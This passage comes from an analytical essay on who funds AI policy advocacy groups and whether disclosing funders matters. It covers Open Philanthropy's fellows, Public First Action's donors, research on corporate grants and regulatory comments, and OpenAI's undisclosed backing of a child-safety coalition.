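Open Philanthropy had faced a similar charge in October 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before with nearly $3 million. Three senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. David Skaggs, a former board chairman of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

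Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that the organisation had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded many people who did not share its concern about catastrophic risks. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not direct fellows to particular offices. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though applicants need not hold any particular worldview. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's budget still came from Open Philanthropy.

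Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That description is too strong for the fellowships, since Politico found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. It better describes an episode at RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, told outside contacts that he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff, and asked them to keep the document "off the public internet". RAND said he made the request because the plan was not final, and that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

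### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards and passes money to three super PACs. One backs Democrats, one backs Republicans and one is bipartisan. In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called it a "dark money" vehicle. Its only known donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million on condition that none of it went to influencing federal elections. Public First Action had already passed at least $5.5 million to the super PACs. If it kept to Anthropic's condition, all of that money must have come from other donors, who can't be identified from the super PACs' filings because these list only the nonprofit. Public First Action said its policy is not to comment on donors.

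Transformer found this ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue. It compared the group unfavourably with Leading the Future, the super PAC on the other side, which names all its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had given $500,000 directly to one of the safety super PACs, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) "seems pretty standard".

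Later filings have made the gap larger. Koltai's (2026) *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an investigation for Bellingcat, reports that Public First Action had given about $24.3 million to the three super PACs by the autumn. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million in July and said that neither gift could go towards electing any candidate for federal, state or local office. So the unnamed share of the election money has more than quadrupled since April. Before Anthropic's second gift, Public First Action said it had raised over $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*), which means about $60 million came from other sources, most of them unnamed.

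The filings do name people who gave directly to the super PACs. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First PAC, the bipartisan super PAC. Amodei and five Anthropic employees supplied about $3.2 million of the $4.9 million it had raised by the end of September. Anthropic keeps its corporate money out of elections, though its leaders give their own. OpenAI makes a similar distinction about its president, Greg Brockman, who says he gives to Leading the Future in a personal capacity.

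Leading the Future's openness has limits too. As a super PAC, it has to report its donors, so it deserves no special credit for naming them. It also funds Build American AI, which is less open. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance law group, filed a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about Leading the Future's two affiliates. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), the group accuses them of using shell companies to hide what they spend money on. The allegation concerns spending, so it doesn't affect the comparison on donors.

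Voters would have struggled to connect either side's advertisements with AI. Koltai found that both networks' advertisements often did not mention AI, and that they praised or attacked President Trump depending on the audience.

### Philanthropic and commercial money

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, discloses far more than any of these groups. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists each donation of $70,000 or more by donor and date, nearly always with the amount. The entries for Coefficient Giving add up to about $47.8 million since June 2022, roughly 96 percent of the money with a published figure. The page also names commercial clients, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though without amounts, and says that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, so it probably has less to lose from openness than a campaign group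 would. Still, its list lets readers see how far it depends on one source, which NetChoice's list of members does not.

In Epoch's case that source is a philanthropist, and people disagree about whether that is as worrying as company funding. The argument for treating them differently is that a company saves money if it defeats a regulation, while a foundation gains nothing if one passes. Levine told Politico it was wrong to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 but pledged that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Under that pledge he would not profit personally, though a more valuable Anthropic would still mean more money for the causes he favours.

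Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare their smaller rivals. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to do the opposite, because only a few rich companies could cope with it. Levine's argument fits California's SB 53, whose heavier duties fall only on the largest companies, while Raji's would fit a licence that every developer needed.

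Critics who see the same problem in tech companies' funding and in funding for AI safety groups care less about the donors' motives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would push Congress towards certain policies without lawmakers knowing about the conflicts of interest. A donor with no financial stake can still crowd out other concerns, such as bias or copyright, by paying for most of the experts who advise lawmakers.

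Anthropic's donations are hard to class as purely philanthropic anyway. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) combines them with money from OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders, for a total of more than $180 million. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in a database of political spending, mentions critics who suspect that the policies Anthropic supports would help its business. Grouping the donors together hides that they are backing opposite policies, but Campaign Legal Center is right that Anthropic is a company with a large stake in the rules.

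A profit motive is a good reason to be more suspicious of a funder, but it doesn't affect whether the audience should know who the funder is. People can give too much weight to a group that seems independent, whether its hidden donor wants higher profits or safer AI. Anyone who thinks the American Edge Project should name its donors has no good reason to excuse Public First Action or the Secure AI Project from doing the same.

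## Whether funding shapes positions and whether disclosure would matter

Groups that technology companies fund mostly agree with those companies, but this doesn't show whether the funding shaped their positions. Chamber of Progress would agree with Google whether Google's money bought its views or Google funded the group because it already held them. More examples of agreement wouldn't show which explanation is right.

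A change of position is more informative. If a group takes a new position soon after a company begins paying it, or drops an argument once the payments stop, the money is more likely to be the cause. Even that isn't proof, since a company may fund a group because it sees the group already moving toward the company's view.

### What nonprofits say after a grant

The Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million to an association of children's dentists that had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay. After the gift, the association described the evidence as "unclear". Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues cite this case in *Hall of Mirrors* (2021). Because the dentists might have changed their minds without the gift, the economists looked for a pattern across thousands of nonprofits.

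A US federal agency that wants to issue a rule generally has to publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and explain how it dealt with them. The economists collected comments from 2003 to 2016 and matched them with tax records of gifts from company foundations. Their sample had 892 large companies, which filed 16,008 comments, and 11,002 nonprofits, which filed 52,488.

The important step was to compare each pair of company and nonprofit with itself over time. For a drug company and a patients' charity, the test is whether the charity comments on the same rules as the company more often than usual in the year after a gift. If both usually comment on most rules about medicines, that overlap doesn't count as an effect of money.

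In the year after a company's gift, a nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Its wording was also closest to the company's in that year, even compared with the same pair's other comments. The economists checked that the two weren't using similar words to argue opposite sides. When a company's recent grantee had commented on a rule, the agency's explanation of the final rule was closer to the company's comment and more likely to cite the company.

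Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. The first, "comments-for-sale", is that nonprofits change what they say in return for money. The second, "comments facilitation", is that a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it about a coming rule and gives them the means to say so. The economists question whether companies could target their gifts so precisely. But they also say that companies' Washington staff watch agencies daily and mobilise allies before a rule arrives, which makes it more plausible that companies could time their gifts well. In a 2018 working paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues concluded that companies use grants to "induce" favourable comments. The published article draws a more cautious conclusion, which the evidence supports.

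Either explanation weakens the idea that funding changes nothing because it goes to groups that already agree with the funder. If funding leads a nonprofit to file a comment when it would otherwise have stayed silent, it changes what the agency hears, even if the nonprofit sincerely holds the position.

The findings apply only loosely to the four groups. The study covers foundations' gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, and only the Abundance Institute is one. It opened eight years after the data end. A regulator is also less likely to mistake a trade association such as NetChoice for a neutral voice. The study excludes gifts made directly from a company's own funds because the economists couldn't trace them. They suspect that companies use such gifts when they are keener to hide their influence.

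A grant is weak evidence of a political purpose. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that 6.3 percent of large American companies' charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave, but most of the companies' charitable giving has some other explanation.

A researcher could run the same kind of test on NetChoice, which files comments with federal agencies, by comparing its comments on state AI laws before and after xAI joined. The researcher would need to know when xAI started paying and how much, and NetChoice doesn't publish the amounts.

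### Copyright, election advertising and TikTok

Chamber of Progress's work on copyright closely matches its funders' interests. In October 2025 the group asked President Trump for an executive order on the lawsuits over AI training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025). The group wanted the Justice and Commerce departments to oppose large classes of plaintiffs and heavy damages, and to argue that training on copyrighted works is "fair use", a legal exception for some unlicensed copying. It estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion.

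At the time, copyright holders were suing Google and the AI image company Midjourney, both corporate partners of Chamber of Progress, as well as Meta, a former partner. Dayen reported that a lawyer who defends Google in one of these cases had co-written a court brief for the group, and that leaked emails showed Google and the group were still coordinating. Chamber of Progress did not respond to his request for comment.

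Coordination goes further than agreement, but it doesn't show that anyone's position changed. Chamber of Progress was already arguing about AI and copyright in 2023, and Adam Kovacevich may have brought his views with him from Google. The group also joined NetChoice in filing a brief in support of Anthropic, which Dayen doesn't list among the group's partners. Either a sincere belief in fair use or its partners' desire for a helpful precedent could explain the brief.

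Meta's departure from Chamber of Progress is a rough test of whether funding shapes the group's positions. The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in Currier (2025), listed Meta as a member in June 2024, when the group launched Generate and Create, a campaign for fair use. By October 2025 Meta was a past partner, and the group was still arguing for fair use. If the Hollywood Reporter's list was current, losing Meta's money did not change the group's position. But Google and Midjourney had the same interest and were still partners, so the group had no financial reason to change.

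Chamber of Progress has supported some AI regulation. On 8 August 2024 it endorsed California's AB 2355, a bill that required political advertisements to disclose AI-made content (Chamber of Progress, 2024). Robert Singleton, its state policy director, said the bill had "the makings of model AI legislation". The bill regulated political advertisers rather than the companies that build AI models, so endorsing it probably did little harm to the partners' interests. Later that month the group asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047, which would have regulated developers. Both positions fit the group's argument that the law should target misuse, but they also fit its partners' interests. An endorsement of a bill that Google or Amazon was fighting would be much better evidence of independence.

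NetChoice has faced pressure from politicians as well as from any members who might withhold their dues. In May 2024 Politico reported that NetChoice had dropped TikTok, which was preparing to challenge a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Two people told Politico that the office of Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had pressed NetChoice to do so, according to Tubefilter's *Facing Congressional pressure, an influential advocacy group ends its relationship with TikTok* (2024). A third said NetChoice acted after learning that the House committee on China planned to investigate organisations with ties to TikTok. A TikTok spokesperson accused Congress of trying to "intimidate private organizations". Hermes (2024) wrote in a Media Law Resource Center newsletter that the episode "disturbed me greatly".

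NetChoice gave up TikTok as a member, and presumably its dues, apparently to avoid trouble with Congress. That counts against the idea that NetChoice is loyal to whoever pays it. But the episode concerns membership, and it would be more useful to know whether NetChoice, which had supported several of TikTok's court cases, argued any differently about TikTok afterwards. The reports from that week came too early to show this.

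Companies may also pay for advocacy that does little for them. Lynette Spillman doubts that trade associations directly raise their members' profits, and she said they are relatively easy to form. Her doubt is about results, so it leaves open whether dues shape positions. Pluribus News reported that industry lobbyists helped write a model privacy law that more than a dozen states passed in some version, but generally failed to stop state social media bills. NetChoice then persuaded courts to block many of the resulting laws, which comes close to the direct benefit that Spillman doubts.

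### Whether knowing the funder changes how people respond

Some companies have clearly thought that disclosure would matter. Bertrand and colleagues quote a 2010 email about outside groups that would defend Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, in which a Monsanto executive wrote that the key was "keeping Monsanto in the background" so that the information stayed credible. They also mention a judge who struck down New York City's ban on large sugary drinks and cited briefs from two nonprofits that had taken money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. It isn't clear whether the judge knew about the money, or whether knowing would have changed the ruling.

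Experiments can test the effect directly by giving people the same text but naming different funders. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues did this with doctors in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent 503 American internists summaries of invented drug trials, and 269 replied. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a government agency), or no one as the funder. The doctors had less confidence in company-funded trials, and their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half what they were after a government-funded trial.

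The doctors marked down well-designed trials as well as poor ones. This supports the critics' premise that people give more weight to a source that seems disinterested, but it also gives the groups reason to worry that readers who learn of a corporate funder may discount a sound argument.

In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found that people who saw information about the donors behind a group's attack ad were more supportive of the candidate it attacked. The effect depended on how the researchers presented the information, so merely publishing donors' names may not be enough. A governor's aide who reads policy letters as part of the job might react less than a voter, or might already know the funders.

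### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In a case closer to AI policy, OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, announced on 9 January that they would merge their rival California ballot measures into one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI supported the measure publicly. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, discussed it on a call with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

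The campaign's funding was harder to see. The San Francisco Standard investigated it, and *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) gives a detailed summary on a VPN company's blog. Three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee on 8 January, and OpenAI pledged $10 million. In February, child safety groups received email requests to support a measure "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required small print on an attached flyer.

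By March the campaign was emailing groups to ask them to endorse general principles on AI and child safety, and the body of the emails did not mention OpenAI. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Its homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI either. The emails named several state assembly members' offices as collaborators, but those offices told the Standard they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill.

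Two of the 14 organisations resigned after they learned that OpenAI was paying for everything, and another first heard of the connection from the Standard. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling". Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join once he discovered OpenAI's involvement. He said he did not want the company writing its own rules for dealing with children. Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, said the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing".

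Journalists could also get the relationship wrong. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, as if the coalition had existed independently of the company.

The resignations are fairly good evidence that disclosure matters, because the two organisations had accepted the principles and left when they learned about the funder. But most of the 14 did not resign, at least in the first reports. It is also hard to know whether the two left because OpenAI was paying or because nobody had told them. If the emails had named OpenAI in the first line, some groups might have declined and others joined without feeling deceived.

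Groups that knew about OpenAI's role also objected to the ballot measure itself. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw it, arguing that its protections for children were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. Anyone could check those objections against the measure's text. General principles are harder to check, so groups asked to endorse them had more need to know who was behind the request.

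OpenAI's reply did not address the emails. The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* quotes a joint reply from the company and coalition members: "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation." International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* reported that the company had not responded to questions about its role as funder and that there was no evidence of wrongdoing.

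OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026) said that groups advocating on AI should "be honest about whom they represent" and not use astroturfing. It did not mention the coalition. It said OpenAI had given nothing to any super PAC, which can be true even if a company funds a ballot measure committee. OpenAI has also subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised it, including Encode. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. OpenAI evidently thinks it matters who funds an advocacy group, at least when that group criticises the company.

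### Names, amounts and notices

The coalition's members could have learned from news reports in January that OpenAI supported the ballot measure, but in March some still did not know that OpenAI was behind the coalition. People can just as easily miss the list of members on NetChoice's website. The list mainly helps journalists and opponents, who can then tell everyone else.

Disclosing amounts would show how far a group depends on one company. A child safety group might accept OpenAI as one of twenty supporters but refuse to join a coalition that OpenAI funds entirely. Amounts with dates would also let researchers compare what a trade association said before and after a company started paying it, as Bertrand and colleagues did with charities. Few op-ed readers would consult the figures, though.

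A notice in the publication itself reaches the people who read it. AI Progress (2025), a 501(c)(4) that works on AI and copyright, included a sentence near the start of a filing to the White House naming its members, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. The notice under Chamber of Progress's endorsement of AB 2355 is less useful. It says that the group's corporate partners have no vote or veto but doesn't name them, so readers don't learn from it that Google and Amazon are partners.

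Notices can also fail. The February flyer named OpenAI, but several groups evidently missed the name or did not understand what it meant. A short notice also can't cover everything a funder stands to gain. Zukas points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, which sells age verification to platforms, and that the measure would have required AI companies to check users' ages. A child safety group would not have learned of that connection from the words "funded by OpenAI."
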